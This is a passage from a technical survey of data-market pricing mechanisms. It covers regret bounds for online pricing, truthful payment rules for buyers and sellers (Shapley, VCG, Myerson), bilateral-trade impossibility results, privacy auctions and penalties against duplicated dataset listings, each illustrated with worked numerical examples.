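Their proof tracks the total weight of all the candidates. The total grows in step with the revenue the market expects to earn. It can never be smaller than the weight of the best candidate alone, which grows in step with what that candidate would have earned. The market's revenue therefore cannot fall far behind. With K candidates and a well-chosen step size, the average shortfall against the best of them is at most

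2 × (highest possible bid) × √(log K / N).

With 100 candidates and a ceiling of $1,000, this comes to about $43 per buyer after 10,000 buyers and $4.30 after a million.

The best price may lie between two candidates, so the list has to become finer as N grows, which is where the log N comes from. A finer list also means more work for the market. A market that expects a million buyers needs ten times as many candidates as one that expects 10,000, and it has to work out how accurate the model would have been for each candidate. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own requirement that the work per buyer not grow with the number of buyers.

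The number of datasets does not appear in the bound, because the market sets one price for the whole collection. More datasets may raise the gain, but never above 1. If the market instead chose among ten prices for each of 20 datasets, it would have to reweight 10²⁰ combinations, too many for any computer. The logarithm in the bound would be 20 times as large, making the bound about 4.5 times as large.

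The guarantee holds for any sequence of bids, as long as the bids stay below a known ceiling and revenue changes gradually with the price. Revenue can still be low when regret is low, because regret is measured against the best price under the same rule for degrading data. If every buyer bids $600, the best price under that rule earns $300 per buyer, half of what a posted price of $600 would earn.

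### An auction first, then a posted price

In *Learn then Decide* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the seller auctions a dataset to the buyers present at its release, then posts a single price for everyone who arrives later. This approach doesn't use degraded data.

In the auction, the seller splits the bidders at random into two groups. It estimates the distribution of values from the bids in one group, calculates the price that would earn the most, and charges that price to the other group. Anyone whose bid reaches the price must buy. The later posted price is the higher of the two auction prices.

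Suppose the first group bids $90, $60 and $50, and the second bids $80, $70 and $30. Ignoring the smoothing that Gao and colleagues apply to the bids, the best price is $50 for the first group and $70 for the second. The second group therefore faces $50, and two of its members buy. The first group faces $70, and only the $90 bidder buys. Later buyers see a price of $70.

Bidders cannot change their own auction price, because it depends only on the other group's bids. They also cannot get a lower price by bidding low and waiting, because the later price is the higher of the two groups' auction prices. A bidder who values the dataset at its auction price or more should buy at once, and one who values it at less will not want it later either. Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the others do, and nobody loses by taking part.

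This protection can leave later buyers facing too high a price. If they resemble the six bidders, a price of $70 brings in $35 per buyer on average, while $50 would bring in about $42. With more bidders, the two groups' estimates move closer together and the loss shrinks.

Gao and colleagues need stronger assumptions than a multiplicative-weights market does. Buyers' values must be independent draws from one smooth distribution, within limits the seller knows. In return, the market learns faster. With records of earlier sales from the same source and n bids for the current dataset, regret is on the order of (log n)² / n, compared with an earlier rate of (log n)^1.5 / n^(2/3). At 10,000 bids, the new figure is about seven times smaller, ignoring constants. For a series of T datasets, where the seller uses the first √T datasets mainly to learn, the average regret is on the order of (log T)²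 / √T.

The proof that honest bidding is in a buyer's interest treats each dataset as a separate sale. If a firm buys all 100 datasets in a series, its bids on the first ten help set the prices of the other 90, and the proof does not rule out that the firm could gain by bidding low at the start.

### Prices for different quantities

Both designs so far sell everything on offer, but many buyers want only part of a large collection. In *Learning to Price Homogeneous Data*, Chen, Huh and Kandasamy (2024) study a seller with many similar records who posts a price for each quantity. Each buyer chooses the quantity that leaves it best off, or buys nothing, without bidding.

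Suppose a seller offers packages of 1,000 and 10,000 records. A small firm values these at $200 and $250, and a large firm at $300 and $1,000. If the two kinds of firm are equally common, the seller does best by charging $200 and $900, for an average of $550 per buyer. The seller cannot charge more than $900 for the larger package, because the large firm would then switch to the smaller one. If more than two-thirds of the buyers are large firms, the seller earns more by offering only the larger package, at $1,000.

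The right prices depend on how common each type of buyer is, which the seller has to learn. Chen and colleagues assume that the seller already knows what each type would pay for each quantity of data. It learns a buyer's type only after a purchase, so if it drops the cheap package that small firms buy, it gets no more information about how common they are and may never find out that it has underestimated their numbers.

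The remedy is for the seller to be optimistic about types it has had little chance to observe. The seller gives the data to the first buyer for free. It then estimates how common each type is from the rounds in which that type would have bought, and adds a margin that shrinks as those rounds accumulate. Over a run of 10,000 buyers, the margin is about 30 percentage points after 100 such rounds and 6 points after 2,500. The seller posts the prices that look best under these inflated estimates, so it keeps trying prices that might attract the types it knows least about.

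Chen and colleagues prove that with m types of buyer, some price schedule with at most m price increases earns as much as any other, so the seller doesn't have to test every possible schedule. When a buyer reveals its type, the seller can calculate what every other schedule would have earned from that buyer. If it couldn't do this, the regret bound would grow exponentially with the number of types.

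If the mix of buyers stays the same, total regret over T buyers is on the order of m√T, ignoring logarithms. If buyers can arrive in any order, the seller needs a different method. When a buyer declines, the seller credits each schedule with what it would have earned from all the types that would not buy at the posted prices. Total regret then rises to the order of m^1.5 √T.

For 10,000 records, 10,000 buyers and two types, the basic formula takes about 250 billion operations per buyer, and a third type raises this to tens of quadrillions. Chen and colleagues show that the search shrinks for very large collections if a few extra records never add much value, or if each extra record adds less than the one before.

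| Design | What the seller must know or assume | Order of average regret | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: bids for accuracy, reweighted prices | A ceiling on bids; any sequence of buyers | √(log N / N) after N buyers | The best single price with degraded data |
| Gao and colleagues: auction, then posted price | Independent values from smooth, related distributions | (log T)² / √T over T datasets | The best posted price for each dataset |
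| Chen and colleagues: prices by quantity | What each type would pay; types revealed after purchase | m / √T for a fixed mix, m^1.5 / √T otherwise | The best price schedule |

### Buyers who come back

All three designs assume that a buyer thinks only about the current sale. However, *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) points out that a returning buyer may skip an early purchase to get a lower price later.

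Regret bounds do not measure this damage, because they treat the bids as fixed. If every buyer values the full gain at $600 but bids $200, the best price for those bids is $200, and the market's regret can go to zero while it earns $100 per buyer. *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (2019) instead compares the seller's revenue with what the seller could have earned from truthful buyers.

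A buyer's incentive to lie depends on how strongly the market reacts to one bid. In the two-price example, suppose the buyer who values the gain at $600 bids $400. If the price is $400, the lie costs nothing. If the price is $800, the buyer gets half the data instead of three-quarters and loses $25, so the average cost is $12.50. The lie also raises the chance of a $400 price on the buyer's next visit by about 0.3 percentage points, which is worth 54 cents. As long as the odds stay near even, the lie pays off only after 24 more visits.

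A smaller lie becomes profitable after fewer visits. A bid of $500 costs the buyer about $3 on average and gains them about 30 cents per visit, so 11 visits are enough to make it profitable. Halving the lie cuts its cost to a quarter but its effect on the price only to about half. Almost any returning buyer can therefore gain from some small lie, though small lies do the market little harm.

The market could shrink the step size from 0.1 to 0.01, so that each bid moves later prices a tenth as much. But it would need about 10,000 buyers to learn what it could have learned from 1,000. Updating the price once per batch of buyers involves a similar trade-off, since the market keeps charging an outdated price until the batch is complete.

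### Making lies cost more

*Differentially Private Online Item Pricing* (2023) combines differential privacy with random sampling to discourage false bids. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to the learning process that no single buyer's bid can change the likely prices by much. Random sampling penalises a false bid immediately. Together they guarantee that a returning buyer cannot gain by bidding further than a certain distance from its true value. This is the weaker kind of truthfulness because the proof assumes that other buyers bid honestly, and it does not rule out small lies.

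A simple version of the random penalty shows why it barely deters small lies. Suppose that in one round out of ten, the market draws a take-it-or-leave-it price at random between zero and $1,000. In such a round, a buyer who values the data at $600 loses $20 on average by bidding $400, because it fails to buy at prices between $400 and $600. If it bids $580, it loses only 20 cents on average. The seller also loses money, because a random price earns $180 on average from an honest buyer of this kind, compared with $600 from the best posted price. Using a random price in one round out of ten therefore costs the seller an average of $42 per buyer.

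When several buyers compete for one item, a bidder who expects to lose can misreport without risk. The seller in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* therefore sometimes offers the item to only one buyer, who wins only by bidding above a reserve price and then pays that price. A buyer who underbids can then lose an item it wanted. A data seller can treat every buyer this way at once, because selling a copy to one buyer still leaves copies for the others.

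Fast learning can make a market easier to deceive. In *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets* (2019), a broker tries to learn how the value of a query depends on its features. It keeps a region of values it still considers possible, and each exploratory price rules out part of that region. With n features, the broker needs at most 20n² times a logarithmic factor exploratory rounds, which is efficient if buyers answer honestly. But if a buyer refuses a price it was willing to pay, the broker may rule out the true value and keep charging too little.

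A seller can limit the opportunities for such lies by learning in some rounds and using what it has learned in others. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) alternates between these two kinds of round. In explore rounds, prices do not depend on anything the buyer does. In exploit rounds, the seller uses what it has learned, and the buyer's answers do not affect later prices, so the buyer has no reason to refuse a worthwhile price. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) relies on the same reasoning for a single buyer who values future savings less than present ones.

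In the explore rounds, a refusal can still lower later prices. Suppose a buyer who values a monthly dataset at $600 refuses it at $500, forgoing a $100 gain. If the refusal cuts the price by $100 for the next 12 months, the buyer saves $1,200. A buyer who counts each month's money as worth half the previous month's would value those savings at just under $100, and would do better to buy. But one who discounts by only 10% a month would value them at about $646. To deter that buyer from refusing, the seller would have to delay the price cut by another 18 months. A seller facing patient buyers must therefore learn very slowly or accept some lying.

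Castro Fernandez (2022), in *Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers*, combines several protections in a pricing algorithm designed for data. Such a market can make a losing bidder wait before bidding again. If the data loses a tenth of its value every week, a four-week wait reduces a $600 dataset to about $394, so a firm that needs current data will hesitate to bid low. Buyers of a historical archive lose little by waiting, because the archive keeps its value.

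The rule also punishes honest buyers. Suppose a firm values the data at $300 and loses because the price is $400. A week later the price falls to $250 and the data is still worth $270 to the firm, so it would buy if the rule allowed it. By the time a four-week ban ends, the data is worth only $197 to the firm, so it doesn't buy.

A ban works only if the market can recognise a returning buyer, because a firm could otherwise bid again under another name. Buyers can also exploit repeat visits if the market shows its price before taking a bid and draws a new price for each visit. A patient buyer can then leave when it sees $800 and keep returning until it sees $400. The market can prevent this by taking a binding bid before revealing the price, or by keeping the same price for everyone over a longer period, although the longer period slows its learning.

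## Proofs about sellers: honest reservation prices

The pricing rules for buyers assume that the data is already available. To buy from the cheapest sellers, a market also has to ask sellers for their reservation prices. Paying sellers according to how much their data helps the buyers gives them a reason to misreport those prices, even though it seems fair.

### How pay for contribution rewards a false cost

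Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for either of two interchangeable datasets but nothing extra for both. Seller A's reservation price is $30 and seller B's is $50. The best outcome is for A to supply the data, which creates $70 of welfare.

The Shapley payment averages each seller's marginal contribution over both orders in which the datasets could arrive. The first dataset to arrive adds $100 and the second adds nothing, so each seller receives $50 whether or not the market uses its data. If A reports its true cost of $30, it supplies the data and keeps $20 after that cost. If A reports $60, the market uses B's data instead, so A keeps the full $50 without supplying anything and welfare falls to $50.

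B now bears a cost of $50 and keeps nothing, so it would like to report $70. A would then like to report $80. As long as both reports stay below $100, each seller gains by reporting the higher price.

The leave-one-out payment pays a seller for the accuracy lost when its data is removed. It fails in a different way, by paying A nothing for data that costs A $30 to share, because B's data would serve the buyer just as well.

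The *VCG payment* is the amount a seller adds to everyone else's total welfare. Without seller A, the buyer would get $100 of value and seller B would bear a $50 cost, for a total of $50. With A, the buyer still gets $100 and B bears no cost, so the total is $100. A receives the $50 difference. A gets this same amount for any report below $50 and loses the sale if it reports more.

| Payment rule | A reports | Data used | A receives | A keeps after costs | Welfare |
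|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $30 | A's | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| Shapley | $60 | B's | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Leave-one-out | $30 | A's | $0 | −$30 | $70 |
| Leave-one-out | $60 | B's | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| VCG | $30 | A's | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| VCG | $60 | B's | $0 | $0 | $50 |

*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025), an early version of *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, analyses markets that can take more or less data from each seller. A seller's cost is the amount it shares multiplied by a cost factor that only the seller knows. The market operator knows how much the buyers benefit and chooses the amounts that maximise welfare given the costs sellers report.

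Let c be a seller's true cost factor, ĉ the one it reports, and f the amount the market takes from it. Under leave-one-out payments, a small increase in ĉ changes the seller's net benefit at the rate

(ĉ − c) × f′ + Σ ĉₖ × fₖ′,

where f′ is the rate at which the market's purchases from this seller change, and fₖ′ the rate for each other seller k. If the seller is honest, the first term is zero. The second term is the change in what the other sellers' data costs, and it is usually not zero. If the market replaces this seller's data with data from others, the term is positive and the seller gains by overstating its cost. If the datasets complement each other, the market buys less from everyone, and the seller gains by understating it.

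The leave-one-out payment is flawed because it rewards a seller for the model's accuracy but leaves out what the other sellers spent to achieve it. The VCG payment corrects this by adding the amount that the seller's presence saves the others. In the example, A's leave-one-out payment is zero and A's presence saves B $50, so A's VCG payment is $50.

Besides their simulation, Fan and colleagues give only a short argument that sellers can manipulate Shapley payments, which is that the payment depends on the seller's own report. Truthful payments can also depend on the report, so this argument doesn't prove that manipulation is possible, but a counterexample such as the one with two datasets does.

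### The smallest payment that keeps a seller honest

The Myerson payment for buyers has a counterpart for sellers. A seller who reports ĉ receives

ĉ × f(ĉ) + ∫ from ĉ to ∞ of f(u) du,

where f(u) is the amount the market would take if the seller reported u. The first term covers the stated cost. The second is a bonus that depends on how much the market would still have bought at higher prices.

Suppose the market would take 10,000 records from a firm that reports a cost of up to $1 per record, 6,000 if it reports up to $2, 2,000 if it reports up to $3, and none above that. The table shows what happens to a firm whose true cost is $1.50.

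| Reported cost per record | Records sold | Payment | True cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| $1.50 | 6,000 | $14,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| $3.00 | 2,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

For each record it buys, the market pays the highest price the seller could have reported and still sold that record. An honest firm sells 2,000 records at $3 each and 4,000 at $2 each. If it reported $1 instead, it would sell another 4,000 at $1 each, which is less than they cost it.

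Myerson's formula works only if reporting a higher cost never leads the market to buy more from a seller. Fan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the market maximises reported welfare. They also prove that no truthful rule with voluntary participation can pay a seller less for the same purchases. A seller with cost c must not gain by reporting a slightly higher cost c′, so the higher report must reduce its payment by at least c times the reduction in the amount sold. A seller with cost c′ must not gain by reporting c, so the difference in payment must be at most c′ times the same amount. As c′ approaches c, the two limits meet, so the amounts sold at each reported cost determine the payments up to a constant. The constant cannot be negative, because a seller too expensive to sell anything would then owe money for taking part. Myerson's formula sets it to zero, the lowest value allowed.

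The Myerson and VCG payments are equal when the market maximises reported welfare and can choose any amounts of data. A small rise in a seller's cost factor lowers the maximum welfare by the rise times the amount of data the seller supplies. Adding up these losses over all higher cost factors gives the welfare that would be lost if the seller left, so Myerson's bonus equals the seller's contribution to welfare. The payments are also equal in the two-dataset example, where the market buys all or nothing. A is paid $50, which is its reported $30 plus a $20 bonus, because the market would still buy from A at any report between $30 and $50.

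"Smallest" here means smallest for a fixed pattern of purchases. A buyer willing to miss some worthwhile deals can often pay less. Suppose a dataset is worth $100 to a buyer, and its only seller's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. To be sure of buying, the buyer must offer $100, which leaves it no gain. If it offers $50, the seller accepts half the time and the buyer gains $25 on average, but average welfare falls from $50 to $37.50.

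*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) derives the cheapest rule for a buyer who knows how sellers' costs are distributed. The buyer replaces each reported cost with a "virtual cost", which adds an allowance for what the seller could have earned by claiming a higher cost. If costs are spread evenly from zero, the virtual cost is twice the reported one, which is why the buyer who values the data at $100 refuses reported costs above $50. The buyer then multiplies each virtual cost by the variance of that seller's data and buys from the seller with the lowest result, because noisier data takes more records to give the same precision. Under this rule, a seller does best on average by reporting honestly if the other sellers do too.

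Truthful payments can take a lot of computation. To calculate VCG payments, the market must work out the best purchases again with each seller left out in turn. For a Myerson payment, it must do so for every higher cost the seller might have reported. This becomes impractical if measuring the benefit means training a large model each time. *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* calls repeated retraining infeasible and studies pricing under computational limits.

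*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) lets sellers set their own prices instead of reporting their costs, so they have no cost report to falsify. Each seller chooses its price anticipating that buyers will decide what to purchase by estimating how much the data improves their models. But a seller without competitors, whose dataset costs it $30 to share and is worth $100 to the buyer, will charge close to $100. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's value and asks for $110, they lose a sale that could have benefited both.

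A buyer can ask sellers for their cost per unit of information, choose the lowest, and pay the second-lowest rate. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) explains that this gets sellers to report their costs honestly if the buyer knows how much information each one has, but fails if only the seller knows. Suppose one firm has 100 units that cost it $1,000 to share, or $10 a unit, and another has 80 units that cost it $1,200, or $15 a unit. The first should win and be paid $15 a unit. But if the second claims to have 150 units, its cost appears to be $8 a unit, so it wins and collects $10 for each of 150 units.

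### Whether the buyers can cover the payments

Payments that make sellers report honestly are of little use if they exceed what the data is worth. Fan and colleagues bound each seller's VCG payment by the value the buyers would lose if that seller's data were removed and nothing else in the market changed. They divide the payment among the buyers in proportion to those losses. If a seller is due $50, and one buyer would lose $60 of value without its data and another $40, the buyers pay $30 and $20. The seller receives all the money, so the market is strictly budget-balanced.

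A buyer who needs several datasets pays a share for each. If each dataset adds less benefit when the buyer already has more data, these shares never add up to more than the total benefit, so no buyer loses by taking part.

The guarantee fails when datasets depend on each other for their value. Suppose a list of customers' ages and a list of their purchases are worth $100 together and nothing apart, and cost their owners $30 and $20 to share. The first owner's participation makes everyone else $80 better off, which is the $100 value to the buyer minus the second owner's $20 cost. The second owner's participation makes everyone else $70 better off. The market would owe the owners these two amounts, a total of $150 for data worth $100.

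Fan and colleagues leave open whether another way of charging buyers would solve this, but none could in the example. Buying from the first owner is worthwhile at any cost up to $80, and from the second at any cost up to $70, so a truthful rule that makes every worthwhile purchase must pay them at least $150 in total. Someone has to provide the missing $50, or the market has to give up some purchases.

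### When buyers and sellers both have something to hide

In practice, a broker often doesn't know how much each buyer's model gains from the data. In the earlier example of a seller who needs $30 and a buyer who values the data at $100, keeping both sides honest left the broker $70 short. No truthful rule that makes every worthwhile sale could have reduced that shortfall.

The buyer's price cannot depend on its own report, or the buyer would have a reason to lie. A buyer who values the data at $31 must also be willing to buy, so the price can't be above $31. The same reasoning applies to every value above $30, so the buyer pays at most $30. Likewise, the seller's payment cannot depend on its own report, and it must satisfy a seller who needs any amount below $100, so the seller receives at least $100. The shortfall is at least $70, which is the whole gain from the sale.

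Fan and colleagues conclude that when both sides hold private information, no mechanism for trading data can have all four of these properties: truthful, voluntary, budget balanced and efficient (always maximising welfare). They also show that a mechanism with the first three can perform arbitrarily badly. In their example, a seller has exactly the data a buyer needs and can share it at no cost. If the sale fails, the buyer keeps its whole prediction error when it could have had none. Any price fixed in advance risks this, because the buyer may value the data at slightly less than that price.

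The result closely follows a theorem about ordinary goods. Vickrey had shown that the four aims conflict when honesty must be each trader's best choice whatever others do. Later work removed the conflict by requiring only that honesty be best when others are honest, but under the mechanisms it proposed, some traders expected to lose by taking part. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that the conflict returns when participation is voluntary, even under this weaker requirement. The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller whose possible values are spread over overlapping ranges.

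They also calculated the smallest outside subsidy that would make every worthwhile sale possible. If the buyer's and the seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100, the subsidy averages $16.67. That equals the average gain from trade, so the subsidy is no smaller under the weaker kind of truthfulness than under Vickrey's approach.

Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this case makes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One way to achieve this is to let each side name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, sell at the midpoint. The buyer then offers less than the data is worth to them, and the seller asks for more than they need. For example, a buyer who values the data at $60 offers about $48 and a seller who needs $40 asks for about $52, so there is no sale, although one would have produced a total gain of $20.

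| Rule | When a sale happens | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher | $16.67 | 100% |
| Splitting the difference | Buyer's value is higher by at least $25 | $14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | Buyer's value is above $50 and seller's below | $12.50 | 75% |

These averages are much better than the worst case. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves more generally that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain. To choose such a price, a market operator needs to know something about the distributions of sellers' costs and buyers' values, which are harder to estimate for a new kind of data than for one with a sales record.

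In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller needs either $10 or $40 and the buyer values the item at either zero or $30. Every worthwhile sale then happens at a fixed price of $20. But their theorem applies again if there is even a small chance of any value in between.

The theorem also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich or poor the trade leaves them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible. This may matter to a person selling something worth a large part of their wealth, but it is less likely to help a large firm buying one dataset among many.

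### Dropping one sale to keep the others honest

With many traders, a market can come close to efficiency without a subsidy. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) gives a rule for markets in which each seller offers one unit of the same item and each buyer wants one unit. The rule prevents at most the least valuable worthwhile sale. This method is now called trade reduction.

Suppose four buyers value the item at $90, $80, $60 and $40, and four sellers need $10, $30, $50 and $90. Three sales are worthwhile. The first candidate price is $65, halfway between the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost. The third buyer would refuse that price, so the rule drops the third sale. The two remaining buyers each pay $60, the third buyer's reported value, and the two remaining sellers each receive $50, the third seller's reported cost. Nobody who trades can influence their own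 price, so honesty is the best choice whatever others do.

The lost sale was worth $10 out of a possible $140. In general, if k sales are worthwhile, the rule keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the possible gain, because it drops only the least valuable sale.

The market also takes in $20 more than it pays out in this case, and the surplus can be far larger. If three buyers each value the item at $100 and three sellers would each sell for nothing, two sales go ahead. The buyers pay $100 each, the sellers receive nothing, and the operator keeps $200. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out this problem and propose a variant in which the sellers receive everything the buyers pay. In the example of four buyers and four sellers, the two remaining buyers would each pay $60 to two of the three cheapest sellers, chosen at random.

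Trade reduction is harder to apply to data. If only one seller has the dataset a buyer needs, there may be only one worthwhile sale, and the rule could drop it. If several sellers have interchangeable datasets, the cheapest seller may be able to supply every buyer with a copy, so matching each buyer with a different seller could be wasteful. Buyers also often need several datasets that work together.

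*Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) describes an earlier truthful mechanism for buyers who want bundles. It achieves strict balance and guarantees at least a sixth of the greatest possible welfare, but each seller still has only one item. Zhang, Bi and colleagues mention a truthful double auction, designed for data, that accounts for conflicts of interest between some buyers. Fan and colleagues name guarantees like McAfee's as a goal for future work on data used to train models.

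### Buying privacy when the data is already on file

In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) design auctions that pay people for lost privacy. In their main example, a hospital already knows whether each patient has an embarrassing condition, and an analyst wants to estimate how many do. Patients cannot lie about their condition because the hospital knows it, but they can lie about how much they value their privacy.

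Ghosh and Roth measure the loss of privacy with differential privacy. If the hospital uses a patient's record at privacy level ε, the record can change the probability of any result, or of any consequence of that result, by at most a factor of about 1 + ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, a patient's 5% chance of being refused insurance would rise to at most about 5.05%. Ghosh and Roth can therefore express a patient's cost as a personal price multiplied by ε.

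An accurate count requires the analyst to buy some privacy from nearly everyone. With 10,000 patients, an estimate that is usually within 100 of the truth must use at least 9,600 records, each with a privacy loss of at least 1/400. If more than 400 patients had a smaller privacy loss, changing the answers of 200 of them could move the true count by 200 without much effect on the distribution of estimates, so the estimate could not usually be within 100 of both counts. Random sampling does not remove this requirement, because everyone who might have been in the sample bears some risk.

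This result turns the problem into a simple auction in which the analyst buys the same amount of privacy from a certain number of people. For an analyst with a fixed budget, Ghosh and Roth's auction works as follows:

1. It sorts the n patients by their reported prices.
2. It finds the largest number k of the cheapest patients who would all accept an equal share of the budget for the use of their records at a level of 1/(n − k).
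3. It counts the positive answers among those k patients, assumes that half of the others are positive, and adds random noise.
4. It pays each of the k patients the smaller of two amounts, an equal share of the budget or the cost of the next patient in line.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and the analyst has $9,000. At a level of 1/100, the 900 cheapest patients each need $9 or less, and the next patient needs $11. The auction uses 900 records and pays $10 for each. The estimate is within about 160 of the true count at least two times out of three.

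A patient whose record the auction buys cannot raise their payment by reporting a higher price, since they would either receive the same $10 or lose the sale. A patient who was left out could get in by reporting a lower price, but the payment would not exceed their cost. Reporting an honest price is therefore best whatever the others do. An unusual complication is that each patient's cost depends on how many others sell. With 950 records, the auction would add less noise, so each patient would lose twice as much privacy.

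An analyst who has an accuracy target instead of a budget can use a VCG auction, which selects the k patients with the lowest costs and pays each of them the next-lowest cost. Ghosh and Roth prove that no truthful, voluntary auction that pays everyone the same price can buy that amount of privacy for less.

### When the asking price reveals the data

These auctions compensate patients for the use of their records, but not for what their reported prices reveal. A person who has just seen a cancer specialist may start asking much more for their medical data, and anyone who notices the increase can guess the reason. Ghosh and Roth prove that if the market must also compensate people for what their prices reveal, and there is no limit on how highly they may value privacy, no voluntary mechanism that asks people for their prices can produce an estimate better than a trivial guess.

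The reason is that the analyst sees the total payment, which reveals something about the patients' prices. Any useful estimate causes the patients a combined privacy loss of at least 0.29, so the total must be at least 0.29 times the lowest price anyone puts on a unit of privacy. An analyst who pays $10,000 can therefore conclude that at least one patient's price is below about $35,000. But differential privacy requires that any total that could occur with one set of prices could also occur with every other set, including those in which everyone asks for a million dollars or more, so no finite payment can meet the requirement.

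Capping the price that patients can ask for makes an auction possible again, but it biases the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition. If half of those 100 and 5% of the other 900 want more than the cap, 50 patients with the condition and 855 without it remain. The analyst finds a rate of 5.5% instead of 10%, and cannot tell from the remaining records how large the error is.

*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) proposes a mechanism that compensates people for anything they reveal, including what they reveal through their prices. The mechanism produces accurate statistics with voluntary participation, but it guarantees only the weaker kind of truthfulness.

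*An Incentive Mechanism for Trading Personal Data in Data Markets* (Biswas, Jung and Palamidessi, 2021) returns to the stronger kind. In its market, people add noise to their own data before handing it over. A buyer first publishes how much privacy it will buy at each price. A person then reports a price and receives that price for each unit, plus the same bonus as in the Myerson payment for sellers.

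Suppose a buyer will take ten units of privacy, minus two for every dollar of the unit price. A person whose true price is $2 would sell six units if they reported it honestly. If the buyer simply paid the stated price, the person would gain nothing by being honest, but would gain $4.50 by claiming $3.50 and selling three units. With the bonus, the person would receive $21 for reporting honestly and give up privacy worth $12 to them, for a net gain of $9. Claiming $3.50 would gain them only $6.75.

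Other people's reports do not affect this payment, so a seller does best by reporting honestly, whatever others report. The proof covers only the reported price. Biswas and colleagues assume that sellers add no more noise than they agreed to, though a seller who secretly adds more would lose less privacy for the same money. The buyer also sees the reported price, so a high price can reveal a medical condition.

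*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) considers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their raw data. It requires an auction that keeps total payments within a budget and gets each participant to report two numbers honestly, the value they place on privacy and the amount of privacy they are prepared to give up. Myerson's formula is designed for a single number, so it does not by itself ensure that both reports are honest. An auction might also deter participants from lying about either number alone and still reward one who misstates both.

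## Proofs about copied data and the division of revenue

Once a buyer has paid for a forecast, the market has to divide the money among the sellers whose data went into it. Agarwal and colleagues start from the Shapley payment, which doesn't keep reservation prices honest but has a strong claim to fairness. As Cong, Luo and colleagues explain in *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), it is the only rule that meets four conditions, known as the Shapley axioms:

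- Balance: the sellers together receive the whole payment.
- Symmetry: two sellers who would add the same amount to any group of other sellers receive the same pay.
- Zero element: a seller who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: the pay for two tasks together equals the sum of the pay for each.

To calculate the payment exactly, the market would have to train a model on every combination of datasets, and 100 datasets have about 10³⁰ combinations. Agarwal and colleagues instead average each seller's contributions over a random sample of the orders in which the datasets could be added. By their theorem, for 100 datasets, about 74,000 orders per dataset are enough to put every share within 0.05 of its exact value 95% of the time, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. That margin is wide, since the average share among 100 sellers is at most 0.01. Narrowing it to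 0.001 would take 2,500 times as many orders.

### How a copy raises a seller's pay

The four conditions apply to a fixed list of sellers, but a seller can add names to it. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, sellers A and B have identical datasets, so each receives half of what a buyer pays. If the buyer pays $12,000, each gets $6,000. If A lists its dataset again under a second name, each of the three identical listings earns a third, and A collects $8,000. The extra listing does not improve the forecast, so the buyer still pays $12,000 and A's extra $2,000 comes out of B's share.

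Copying also pays when datasets overlap only partly. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding one copy never lowers a seller's total Shapley payment if returns diminish, meaning that a dataset adds less value when the buyer already has more data. In the paper's example with three sellers, one seller's data adds 3 units of value if it arrives first, 2 on average if it arrives second, and 1 if it arrives last, so the seller earns 2. If the seller also lists a copy, only the listing that arrives earlier adds value, but it arrives before both competitors' data half the time, and the seller's total pay rises to 2⅓.

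### A penalty for similarity

Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by reducing each Shapley payment according to how similar the dataset is to the others on sale. They score similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, add up a listing's scores against all other listings, and multiply its payment by

exp(−λ × total similarity).

Their theorem sets λ to log 2, so each other identical listing halves a listing's payment. A's and B's listings are identical, so each seller receives $3,000, a quarter of the revenue. If A lists its data twice, each of the three listings has a Shapley payment of $4,000, which the two other identical listings reduce to $1,000. A then earns $2,000 in total, a sixth of the revenue.

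| Rule | A's listings | A receives | B receives | Undistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Shapley | 2 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Shapley with penalty | 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Shapley with penalty | 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

Copying now costs A $1,000, but half of the revenue is left undistributed even when nobody cheats. A's copy also costs B $2,000, so A might accept its own loss to drive B out of the market.

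Agarwal and colleagues work out which penalties prevent copying. If f(x) is the fraction of its Shapley payment that a listing with total similarity x keeps, then for any number of copies c the penalty must satisfy

(c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x).

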